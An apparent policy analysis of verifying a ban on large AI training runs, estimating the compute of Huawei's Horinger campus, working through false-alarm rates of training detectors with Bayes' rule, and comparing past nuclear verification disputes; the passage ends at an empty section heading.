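No ban on AI training applies to Huawei's data center campus at Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. Outsiders have studied the campus closely, so it is a useful example, but only of what they can infer. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's computing capacity from satellite images, public documents and Huawei's chip sales.

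### Three zones, two of them for AI

Huawei did not hide the site. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) reported a groundbreaking ceremony on October 8, 2023, gave the area as 398 hectares and said Huawei planned room for more than a million servers. It described the campus as a general cloud computing center, with AI as one of several uses. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing in all three zones of the campus (West, South and North) began after the ceremony.

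The buildings in the three zones are nearly identical three-story blocks, so their shape and floor area don't show which ones hold AI chips. The cooling equipment is more informative. In a sharp image from August 18, 2026, two buildings in the South zone have many cooling towers and air-cooled chillers on their roofs. In the North zone, one building has three cooling towers and several small chillers, and Cottier and Bye could see no cooling equipment on another. They concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips. The cooling equipment there had not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that builders were still installing it.

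Leaving out the North zone makes sense when estimating the campus's total capacity, but it would not show that the zone complies with a rule as strict as the draft agreement's. Three cooling towers could probably remove the 6 megawatts of heat from 5,000 H100s. There is no sign of such a cluster in the North zone, but the images are not enough to rule one out.

### Which buildings are running

Four buildings in the West and South zones look complete. Epoch AI looked for moving fans and water vapor to judge which were running. A satellite's camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan can leave colored "ghosts" in the image. The table shows the evidence for each building and the power and computing capacity each building adds to Epoch AI's total.

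| Building | Evidence | Running from | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, West | Moving fans in June 2025, vapor in March 2026 | June 11, 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4, South | Moving fans and parked cars | May 12, 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5, South | Moving fans | August 18, 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2, West | Looks complete, no sign of operation | December 22, 2026 (forecast) | 46 MW | 23,000 |
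| 6, South | Under construction | February 2028 (forecast) | 135 MW | 37,000 |

The first three dates are when the images were taken, and the computers may have started earlier. Building 1 was structurally complete on February 24, 2025, so it could have begun running at any time between then and June 11.

Building 4 was harder to judge. In March 2026 its cooling towers were in place, but a crane still stood over the building and no vapor was visible, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully running. The missing vapor would have been weak evidence without the crane. For Building 2, the best clue was the local government's announcement in September that the building had passed a formal completion step. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers.

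Epoch AI adds a building's full estimated capacity on the day it first counts the building as running, but the building may be using less power than that. Epoch AI says average power use across the sites in its database is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

### From 286 megawatts to 81,000 H100-equivalents

The cooling model puts the combined IT power of the four complete buildings at 286 megawatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. The result is about 216 megawatts, of which 170 were in the three buildings running in August 2026.

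Nobody outside has seen the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales:

1. They took the date when each building started running and went back four months, their assumption for the time between a chip's sale and its use.
2. They looked up which chips Huawei had been selling by then. This gave a mixture of the Ascend 910C and the older 910B for Building 1, and only the 910C for the others.
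3. They estimated how many of these chips would fill the racks. The answer was about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B, which works out at 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip.
4. They converted the chips into H100-equivalents. Huawei's disclosures put the 910C at about 0.76 of an H100.

The result is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. At its peak, a site of that size performs 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second.

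Cottier and Bye checked that Huawei could have supplied so many chips. They estimate that it had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have taken a little over 11 percent. SemiAnalysis separately put 2025 shipments of the 910C at 653,000, which is also far more than Horinger would have needed. Comparing the Horinger estimate with Huawei's supply could have shown that it was impossibly high, but half or twice as many chips would also have been within that supply.

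### The assumptions that matter most

The rack occupancy rate is one of the weakest inputs because it is an average for a whole district, including other companies' data centers. Occupancy can vary widely between sites, as it does at VNET, a Chinese data center operator. In mid-2024, customers were using 76 percent of the capacity that VNET leases out in large blocks, coincidentally the same figure as at Horinger, but the rate was 95 percent at its mature sites and only 46 percent at sites that were still filling up (VNET, 2024). Horinger's buildings are new, which suggests a low rate, though Huawei may fill its own halls faster than a landlord finds tenants.

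Chip performance is also uncertain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, researchers at DeepSeek concluded that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, while Cottier and Bye use 76 percent. The lower figure may partly reflect how well real programs run on the chip. If so, an analyst who also assumed low utilization would count the same weakness twice.

Which chip the site uses matters more. It is unusually safe to infer that this site uses Huawei chips, since Huawei owns it and makes its own chips. If the same 170 megawatts powered recent Nvidia chips instead, the site would have about 206,000 H100-equivalents, based on the GB200's H100-equivalents per megawatt.

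To estimate a building's computing power from its electrical power, an analyst needs to know the chip model, not just that Huawei made it. Epoch AI expects Building 6 to hold the newer Ascend 950DT, and its forecast implies that each chip equals only about half an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. An analyst who applied the power-to-computing ratio of the running buildings to Building 6 would expect 64,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI expects 37,000.

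### How long a large training run would take

Assume a utilization of 35 percent of the site's peak speed, somewhat lower than the half assumed in the draft agreement's own calculation, because it is hard to keep so many chips busy on one job. For a run of 10^26 operations, about 30 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's:

1.6 × 10^20 × 0.35 = 5.6 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (5.6 × 10^19) = 1.79 million seconds, or about 21 days

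Cottier and Bye estimate that Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, so it would need a day and a half at the same utilization. The next table changes one assumption at a time for Horinger.

| Assumption | H100-equivalents | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central estimate, 35 percent utilization | 81,000 | 21 |
| True IT power lower than estimated by a factor of 1.4 | 58,000 | 29 |
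| True IT power higher than estimated by a factor of 1.4 | 113,000 | 15 |
| Racks 46 percent full | 49,000 | 34 |
| Racks 95 percent full | 101,000 | 17 |
| 910C equal to 0.6 of an H100 | 64,000 | 26 |
| Recent Nvidia chips using the same power | 206,000 | 8 |
| 50 percent utilization | 81,000 | 14 |
| 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed | 81,000 | 41 |

The last row concerns arithmetic precision. H100-equivalents measure speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but developers often train in 16-bit. If Huawei's chips, like the H100, are about half as fast in 16-bit, the run would take about twice as long.

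All these times also assume that a single training run uses the whole site. The three operating buildings are in two zones, and a developer would have to connect the buildings well enough to train one model across them. Building 5 alone would take about 42 days to perform 10^26 operations.

Proposed limits on training differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development, four of which would prohibit training above a specific size. The times below are based on Epoch AI's central estimate and both ends of its 90 percent interval.

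| Limit on a training run | With 36,000 | With 81,000 | With 141,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (the 2025 draft agreement) | 11 hours | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^25 (one other proposal) | 4.6 days | 2.1 days | 1.2 days |
| 10^26 (for comparison) | 46 days | 21 days | 12 days |
| 10^27 (two other proposals) | 15 months | 7 months | 4 months |

Even at the low end of its estimated computing capacity, Horinger could reach the draft agreement's upper training limit within half a day. At the central estimate, it would pass the post-training limit in half an hour. Building 1 alone would need 21 hours for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so it could have completed about 300 such runs in the nine months between June 11, 2025, and March 5, 2026, a period for which Epoch AI's timeline has no entry for the site.

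With a limit of 10^27, the site's history becomes useful. If every building had worked on a single training run at 35 percent utilization from the day Epoch AI first counted that building as operating, the total would have reached about 6 × 10^26 by August 18, 2026, and about 1.15 × 10^27 by December 5. In August, an analyst could have argued that Horinger had probably not yet had time for a prohibited run. By December, that argument fails at the central capacity estimate, though it would still hold if the true capacity were near the bottom of the interval.

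Two of the proposals also limit processing speed, a rule that can be applied without knowing what the chips are doing. One sets the limit at 10^19 operations per second, and Horinger would exceed it anywhere in Epoch AI's interval, which runs from 0.7 to 2.8 × 10^20. The other sets it at 10^20, which falls inside that interval, so even the most thorough public study of the site could not settle whether Horinger exceeds it. The central estimate is above 10^20, but it would fall below if the rule counted 16-bit operations and Huawei's chips perform those at half speed.

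### What the chips are doing

The calculation shows what Horinger could do, but there is very little public evidence about how it is used. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a varied set of users and applications. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which Huawei designed mainly for training and running large models. This is good evidence that the site holds AI chips, but it doesn't help determine whether they are used for training or for running models, because the servers are designed for both.

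The type of chip does not show what a data center is used for either. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia to serve users, and has no current plans to train on them. Huawei advertises large systems built from the same chip for both training and serving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025). An analyst who learned that Building 6 had received its 950DTs would still not know which of the two Huawei intended them for.

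Chinese chips may also be good enough for training, not just inference. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has more than twice that many running. If Meituan's claim is true, Horinger has enough chips to train a very large model, although networking or software might still be an obstacle.

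If a treaty banned training tomorrow, an analyst could show that Horinger exists, that three large buildings there have been running, and that they very probably hold AI chips. The analyst's only evidence that somebody was training a model there would be that the site was capable of it.

### The campus at Ulanqab

Unlike Huawei at Horinger, VNET has spoken of training at its campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. On a call with investors in August 2024, VNET said the campus "will support large language model training demand", especially from internet, autonomous driving and financial companies. It added that most of the site's orders were for AI.

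Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the campus has 221 megawatts of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents, all from 910C chips. At 35 percent utilization, it could reach the draft agreement's upper limit in a little over three hours and perform 10^26 operations in about 14 days. Epoch AI assigns this campus 17 percent more computing capacity per megawatt than Horinger, although it assumes almost the same chips at both. The difference presumably comes from how its researchers modeled each site, which is another reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

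The evidence that Ulanqab is running is weaker than the evidence for Horinger. Epoch AI reported no moving fans or vapor there and assumed that each building started operating three months after its structure was complete. Epoch AI also names ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as the likely owner and user of the chips, but marks both as speculative.

VNET's statement makes training at Ulanqab more likely, but it was a forecast for investors, made nearly a year before the first building opened by Epoch AI's dating, when demand for training was a good reason to buy shares in a data center company. VNET provides the building and the power, and its tenants may change what they run without telling it. A year later, VNET (2025) described AI demand in China as including both training and inference. If ByteDance or another tenant has since moved its training elsewhere and now uses the campus to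 serve its apps, an investigator who relied on VNET's 2024 statement would look at the wrong site.

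## How many alarms would be false

How much an alarm means depends on how often law-abiding data centers would also set it off. Nobody appears to have published this false positive rate for any method of detecting AI training from outside a real data center. The closest figures are one measured on chips and one chosen for a simulation.

### What the known rates cover

Rahman and Tajdari measured the 3.1 percent false positive rate using the chips' own readings, which an outside observer would not have. Their classifier caught 98.90 percent of the training runs, and its precision, the share of alarms that were right, was 97.39 percent. Precision depends on how much of the test was training, which in this case was 867 of the 1,404 runs. If only 2 runs in 1,000 had been training, about 6 percent of the classifier's alarms would have been right.

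Kimpson and colleagues chose the 1 percent false-alarm rate of the simulated site meter. They ran their detector on simulated sites without a main training run and set the alarm threshold so that 1 percent of those sites exceeded it. They warn that the rate would hold at a real site only if its lawful work resembled the simulated work.

They also simulated five loads that train no model, including a power controller that switches up and down and a server whose requests arrive in regular waves. Three classifiers, again set for 1 percent false alarms, flagged each load at least 97 percent of the time. The false alarm rate across many sites would therefore depend heavily on how many lawfully run such loads. If one innocent site in 20 did, the overall false alarm rate would be about 6 percent, and the same sites would be flagged repeatedly.

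Testing a detector on the examples used to tune it doesn't show how often it would raise false alarms on new ones. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold of their extra rule so that it relabeled none of their 420 recordings of inference and non-AI computing as training, which guaranteed that the rule would add no false alarms on those recordings.

Even if the detector raised no false alarms on fresh recordings, its true false-alarm rate could still be several percent. As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent tests, its true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence. For 420 tests, that limit is 0.7 percent. But the 420 recordings covered only 42 different workloads, ten times each, and for 42 independent tests the limit is about 7 percent.

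A low false-alarm rate is hard to establish for whole data centers because there are so few large ones. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent would take about 60 sites known to be innocent, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. Heim and Pilz's estimates imply that the world had only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023. Watching each site for longer would not make up for the shortage, since an innocent site that shows a pulse today will probably show it again tomorrow.

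### A thousand sites and two breaches

We can still calculate how many alarms would be false at any given rate. As a hypothetical example, suppose that inspectors screen 1,000 data centers, 2 of which are breaching a training ban, and that the detector flags 90 percent of breaches and 5 percent of innocent sites.

1. True alarms: 90 percent of 2 sites = 1.8.
2. False alarms: 5 percent of 998 sites = 49.9.
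3. Chance that an alarm is right: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 49.9) = 3.5 percent.

It is tempting to think that a detector with a 5 percent false positive rate is right 95 percent of the time when it raises an alarm. But innocent sites outnumber guilty ones by 499 to 1, so even a small share of them produces most of the alarms. The share of examined sites that are really in breach is the base rate, here 0.2 percent, and Bayes' rule combines it with the detector's error rates:

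chance that an alarm is right = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The next table keeps the detection rate at 90 percent and changes the other two numbers.

| Sites in breach, out of 1,000 | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 64% |
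| 20 | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 0.9 | 99% |

With two breaches, even a false positive rate of 0.1 percent leaves about one alarm in three wrong. With 100 breaches, two out of three of the original detector's alarms are right, though its error rates are the same as before. The detector is more useful for clearing sites. In the first row, a site that it doesn't flag has only about a 0.02 percent chance of being in breach, a tenth of the chance before screening.

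The base rate of breaches is unknown because the treaty doesn't exist. Inspectors could raise it by screening only sites they already had reason to suspect, such as those named by an informant. A treaty with low limits would lower it. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the number of candidate buildings grows as the facilities that matter get smaller. If inspectors had to screen 20,000 buildings to find the same two breaches, they would get about 1,000 false alarms, and 0.2 percent of alarms would be correct.

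Repeated screening adds false alarms. If the detector with a 5 percent false alarm rate checked every site once a month and its errors were independent, it would flag 46 percent of the innocent sites at least once in a year.

Kimpson and colleagues' day-long test copes better with repeated checks. For each five-minute period, it finds *p*, the share of simulated innocent periods that score at least as high. It then converts *p* into a multiplier, 1 ÷ (2√*p*). If only 1 percent of innocent periods score at least as high, the multiplier is 5, while a middling period gives about 0.7. The test multiplies these together and raises an alarm if the product passes 1,000. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, it raised three false alarms.

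In theory, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1 percent however long the test runs. But periods without prohibited training tend to shrink the product of the multipliers, so a site that behaved lawfully for months before it started prohibited training would take longer to catch. Inspectors could avoid this by restarting the test every day, but across 1,000 sites that would produce about one false alarm a day. The 0.1 percent limit also assumes that errors in different periods are independent. If a lawful site had a steady pulse that produced a multiplier of 5 in every period, it would set off the alarm in 25 minutes.

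### How far one piece of evidence should move an analyst

Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the site is cheating than if it is not. For the first detector, it is 90 ÷ 5 = 18. The odds of a breach start at 1 to 499, and the alarm raises them to 18 to 499, which is again a probability of 3.5 percent. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the ratio is 900.

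If an observation is equally likely under lawful inference and prohibited training, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. For example, learning that a site full of AI chips uses 100 megawatts around the clock shouldn't change an analyst's suspicion if a site that serves users would be just as likely to do so as one doing prohibited training. More images of the same busy site wouldn't help.

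The ratio also depends on which innocent explanation the analyst has in mind. Rows of cooling towers are much more likely at a data center than at a warehouse, so they are strong evidence against a warehouse but no evidence against a lawful data center. Ruling out warehouses, steelworks and bitcoin mines does not help distinguish prohibited training from lawful AI computing, though it may make the analyst feel that the case is getting stronger.

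Lawful training is an especially awkward alternative explanation for an alarm, because the draft treaty allows approved runs and small ones. The simulated site meter has a detection rate of 96 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so the ratio of the two is about 96. If 30 percent of the innocent sites were doing a lawful run as their main job, the meter would flag about 29 percent of all innocent sites, and the ratio would fall to about 3.

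Kimpson and colleagues compared their detector with a near-ideal one based on likelihood ratios, which compares how well the typical power patterns of training and of inference each explain a recording. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the near-ideal detector caught every undisguised training run in the simulation. But they gave it the exact average patterns of both kinds of site, which an inspector at a real data center would not know. Better recordings of lawful work might therefore help inspectors more than a more sophisticated detector.

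### Three sensors that measure one quantity

An analyst might find that a site has cooling for 100 megawatts, that its chillers look warm in a thermal image and that its substation delivers about 100 megawatts. Anyone who knows the power draw can predict the other two observations, whatever the computers are doing, because the electricity leaves as heat. The three observations are therefore not separate confirmations. Kimpson and colleagues, in their work on energy totals, accordingly use power to estimate how much computation ran, not what kind it was.

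Treating such sensors as independent can produce a large error. Suppose that each of three sensors flags 90 percent of breaches and 5 percent of innocent sites, and that inspectors act only when all three flag a site.

| | If the errors are independent | If the sensors always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches flagged by all three | 73% | 90% |
| Innocent sites flagged by all three | 0.0125% | 5% |
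| False alarms among 998 innocent sites | 0.1 | 50 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5,832 | 18 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 92% | 3.5% |

Real sensors would fall somewhere between the two columns. Measurements of cooling, heat and power would be close to the right-hand column as evidence about a data center's purpose, with a true ratio probably nearer to 1 than to 18.

Agreement among the three still helps establish a site's size, because each is prone to different errors. A reliable power reading at Fairwater, for example, could have exposed the mistake about the fans. But agreement only makes the analyst more confident about the site's size, which can be the same for a lawful site and an unlawful one.

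Wasil and colleagues suggest that several methods together could work like slices of Swiss cheese, with each covering the holes in the others. This requires the methods to fail in different ways. Thermal images and total energy use share a weakness, since neither separates training from serving users. Job records or a whistleblower could help more because, although records can be forged and witnesses can lie, heat from inference doesn't make either one wrong. An analyst still has to check where each report came from, because a news story and an intelligence tip that trace back to the same employee are only one piece of evidence.

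### What each error costs

An analyst who lowers the alarm threshold catches more breaches but also flags more innocent sites. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that each sample comes from training, so its user can set the threshold. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to bother its customers.

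The best place for the line depends on the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a site is in breach, *F* the cost of acting against an innocent site, and *M* the cost of ignoring a breach. If correct decisions cost nothing, then:

expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × *F*

expected cost of not acting = *p* × *M*

Acting and not acting have the same expected harm when the probability of a breach is *p* = *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a missed breach. Above this break-even probability, acting is the better choice. If a missed breach does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8 percent.

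The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm leads to, so one threshold can't serve every purpose. The harm values in the next table are invented, and the last column assumes the base rate of 2 in 1,000.

| Response to an alarm | Cost of a missed breach ÷ cost of a false alarm | Break-even probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a sharper image | 1,000 | 0.1% | None, the base rate is enough |
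| Request a visit | 20 | 4.8% | 25 |
| Accuse the state publicly | 1 | 50% | 499 |
| Impose sanctions | 1/9 | 90% | 4,491 |

An alarm from the first detector, which has a ratio of 18, would justify buying the image but not quite a visit. If the detector's false positive rate were 0.1 percent, an alarm would justify an accusation but not sanctions.

Inspectors may also be allowed few visits, so each one spent on a false alarm matters more. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). If inspectors had seven visits for the 52 alarms in the screening example and chose among them at random, they would have about a 13 percent chance of visiting any particular flagged breach.

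False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring system, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But if a cheater can pass off real evidence of cheating as a malfunction, the threat of discovery is a weaker deterrent.

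### Error rates that inspectors set in advance

In nuclear material accounting, inspectors can choose a false-alarm probability before they measure anything and then calculate how large a loss they would detect. They compare what a plant should hold with what it does hold:

missing material = starting stock + deliveries − shipments − final stock

Every measurement is slightly off, so the result is rarely exactly zero, even at a plant where no material is missing. Suppose the combined error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. Inspectors who accept a false alarm in 5 percent of balances where nothing is missing would set the alarm threshold at 3.3 kilograms. They would then detect a loss of 8 kilograms 99 percent of the time, but a loss of 4 kilograms only 64 percent of the time.

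The same calculation works for a limit on data center size. The table applies it to Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, which have an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The table assumes a treaty limit of 100 megawatts and errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Alarm if the estimate exceeds | False alarms at a site that uses exactly 100 MW | Detection of a site that uses 200 MW |
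|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 50% | 99.6% |
| 120 MW | 24% | 97% |
| 154 MW | 5% | 84% |
| 184 MW | 1% | 63% |

With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of catching a site only once it used about 216 megawatts, more than twice the limit. That might be good enough for a treaty concerned with very large sites. A comparable calculation for a ban on training isn't possible yet, because it requires data on how much readings vary at real, lawful sites.

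Nuclear inspectors can calculate false-alarm rates for declared material because the state lets them measure it. They have no such basis for secret sites. To find those, they rely on tips from intelligence agencies and their own limited information, then investigate suspect sites (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Looking for an undeclared data center from outside is much more like searching for a secret nuclear site than measuring declared material.

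Past success in nuclear verification doesn't establish the missing detection rate. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and detected them all. If there were three attempts, catching all three would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent. The record also omits any breaches that nobody discovered. An earlier system that concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

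Taking air samples across a region to find secret nuclear work is a closer parallel. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) describes a study which found that the cost of a sampling network depends strongly on the detection probability and false-alarm rate that its users accept. The cost also depends on the activity, because separating plutonium is relatively easy to detect and enriching uranium in centrifuges is the hardest. To recognize a suspicious sample, analysts need to know what lawful plants emit, but operators of commercial plants have been reluctant to publish daily or hourly figures. Data center operators might be just as reluctant to share recordings of their power draw.

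### When the cheater knows the error rates

The screening example treated the number of cheaters as fixed, but a state can look at the inspectors' error rates before it decides whether to cheat. Game theorists use models called inspection games to analyze the two sides' choices together.

In a simple version, a state gains *G* by cheating and faces a penalty *P* whenever the alarm goes off. The detector flags a share *D* of breaches and a share *A* of innocent sites.

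result of complying = −*A* × *P*

result of cheating = *G* − *D* × *P*

A state does better by complying if (*D* − *A*) × *P* is greater than *G*, where *D* is the detection rate, *A* the false alarm rate, *P* the penalty and *G* the gain from cheating. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. With 90 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms, the penalty has to be about 1.2 times the gain. If inspectors lowered the threshold to catch 95 percent of breaches and flagged 40 percent of innocent sites as a result, the penalty would have to be about 1.8 times the gain, so the same penalty would deter fewer states even though inspectors caught more of the breaches. If a detector flagged guilty and innocent sites equally often (a likelihood ratio of 1), no penalty would deter cheating.

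*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses a similar rule without the false-alarm term, in which cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Omitting false alarms is a fair approximation if a later investigation clears the innocent before anyone punishes them.

Inspectors make choices too. Suppose that a visit always reveals a breach. If the state never cheated, the inspectors would save money by staying at home, and then the state could safely cheat. In the standard solution, both sides act unpredictably, and the state cheats just often enough that a visit is barely worth its cost:

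probability of cheating = cost of a visit ÷ cost of a missed breach

If the cost of a visit is a hundredth of the harm from a missed breach, the state cheats 1 percent of the time. A harsher penalty doesn't change this rate, because the inspectors respond to it by visiting less often. Cheaper inspections do reduce cheating.

The model assumes that each side knows what the other wants, which may be the hardest thing to know about advanced AI. Daley notes that a large enough lead might give a state a lasting and decisive advantage. A government that believed this might set *G* so high that no realistic penalty would deter it.

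### Opposite verdicts from the same alarm

Two competent analysts can see the same alarm, with its likelihood ratio of 18, and reach opposite conclusions. A worst-case analyst, who thinks the rival state has a strong motive, puts the chance of a breach at 20 percent before the alarm and 82 percent after it. A cautious analyst starts from the 2 in 1,000 of the screening example and ends at 3.5 percent.

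The two analysts may also disagree about how bad each error is. The worst-case analyst considers a missed breach 20 times as bad as a false accusation and would act if the probability of a breach were at least 4.8 percent. The cautious analyst considers both errors equally bad and would act at 50 percent. In this example, their verdicts differ because their base rates differ. If they swapped base rates but kept their thresholds, their verdicts would also swap.

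Uncertain measurements widen the gap between worst-case and cautious analysts. If the proposed limit of 10^20 operations per second applied to Horinger, Epoch AI's interval would include values on both sides of it. A worst-case analyst could correctly point out that a breach is possible, and a cautious one that it hasn't been established.

More data would bring the analysts' estimates closer together only if it were more likely under one explanation than the other. After another year of images showing a busy data center, their estimates would still be 82 and 3.5 percent. If their original evidence had instead had a likelihood ratio of 5,000, as authentic records of a prohibited run might, they would have reached 99.9 and 91 percent, and both would have acted.

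Governments have had this argument before, over a complete ban on nuclear tests. A state could muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Daley describes how opponents of the ban assumed conditions that favored the cheater and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters emphasized how difficult muffling was and what would happen to a state that was caught. The muffling effect was real, but governments still had to decide how much risk to accept.

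For AI, Daley proposes joint tests before negotiating positions become fixed. The tests would use agreed assumptions about the cheater, be independently replicated and have stated margins of error. These could give both analysts the same likelihood ratio for an alarm. The analysts' governments would still have to agree on how probable a breach must be to justify each kind of response, preferably before the first alarm about a particular country.

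## How suspicions about a site have been and could be settled

An alarm about a data center gives only a probability of a violation, so a government that takes it seriously has to find out more. Governments have often had to investigate suspected nuclear, chemical and missile sites. In several cases the physical evidence was accurate, but officials drew the wrong conclusion from it. In another, officials were right about the violation, but the other side took six years to admit it.

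### Empty tunnels in North Korea

In 1998, US officials suspected North Korea of building an underground nuclear site at Kumchang-ri. A 1994 deal, the Agreed Framework, barred the country from building new reactors of the type that had produced its plutonium. *Kumchangni*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the clues: an artificial lake with high-voltage wire around it, a large military guard, and an excavation of 400,000 cubic meters, enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. In October, a South Korean lawmaker said the wiring, the dam and the presence of elite engineers proved the site was nuclear.

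North Korea said the site was for storing food. Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, gave a more general reason for doubt in *North Korea's Underground Construction*, which was that the country puts many kinds of facilities underground. He advised the United States to demand an inspection before drawing conclusions.

Two days of talks in Pyongyang in November failed to produce acceptable terms for U.S. access to the suspected nuclear site at Geumchang-ri, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that North Korea first asked for $300 million and later accepted food aid instead. It received 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million.

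The two governments reached an agreement in March 1999, and a team of 14 Americans arrived in May. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's report on the visit. The team spent three days at the site, measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, and crossed them several times by a route it had chosen. It found tunnels that were mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The dams and the substation were real, but the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor.

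The visit took three days, but it came seven months after the lawmaker's claim. The State Department concluded only that the site did not violate the agreement "at present", and FAS notes that North Korea could still have adapted it with substantial modifications. A second team visited in May 2000 and found the tunnels unchanged and empty, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

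An inspector who found an empty data hall would face the same limit, since the owner could install servers a few months later. Seven months would also be long enough to remove servers already there, though the heavy power cables and cooling pipes would be harder to explain.

### A tremor in the Kara Sea

On August 16, 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the treaty banning nuclear tests a year earlier. According to RFE/RL, CIA analysts initially told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion. Russia denied it and demanded an apology.

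The tremor's location was the best evidence against a nuclear test. Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, explain that it came from under the Kara Sea, around 100 kilometers from the test site, where the water is about 400 meters deep. A test there would have required a huge drilling operation, and nobody had seen one.

Readers can check the tremor's location with simple arithmetic. An earthquake or explosion sends out P waves, which compress the rock, and slower S waves, which shear it. Over such distances they travel at roughly 8 and 4.5 kilometers per second, so the gap between their arrivals grows by about one second for every 10 kilometers. At a station in northern Finland, the gap was about eight seconds longer for the tremor than for a Soviet nuclear test in 1990, so the tremor was about 80 kilometers farther from the station.

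The P waves were also weaker relative to the S waves than would be normal for an explosion. An aftershock followed about four hours later. Aftershocks are common after earthquakes, but those of a small nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect.

An international data center had located the tremor automatically within about an hour, but at the end of August US spokesmen were still saying that it had "explosive characteristics", and in late September other officials called it unresolved. The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) came out on November 4, 80 days after the tremor. It said the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but that experts could not be certain whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reported that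 by then the seismologist Lynn Sykes was describing a strong consensus in four countries that it was a small earthquake.

The suspicion was understandable. The CIA also concluded that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the test site in mid-August, so officials had wrongly connected two real events. An analyst could make a similar mistake if a large shipment of AI chips entered a country in the same month that a new data center started up there.

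The biggest help was that outsiders had their own data. Richards and Kim used the Finnish station because the nearest station in the treaty's network was out of service. More than 10,000 seismic stations around the world were built for purposes other than monitoring this treaty. Data centers have no comparable public record. Satellite images are widely available, but usually only the operator, its suppliers and its utility have detailed power data.

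### A hotel foundation, a cotton mill and some trucks

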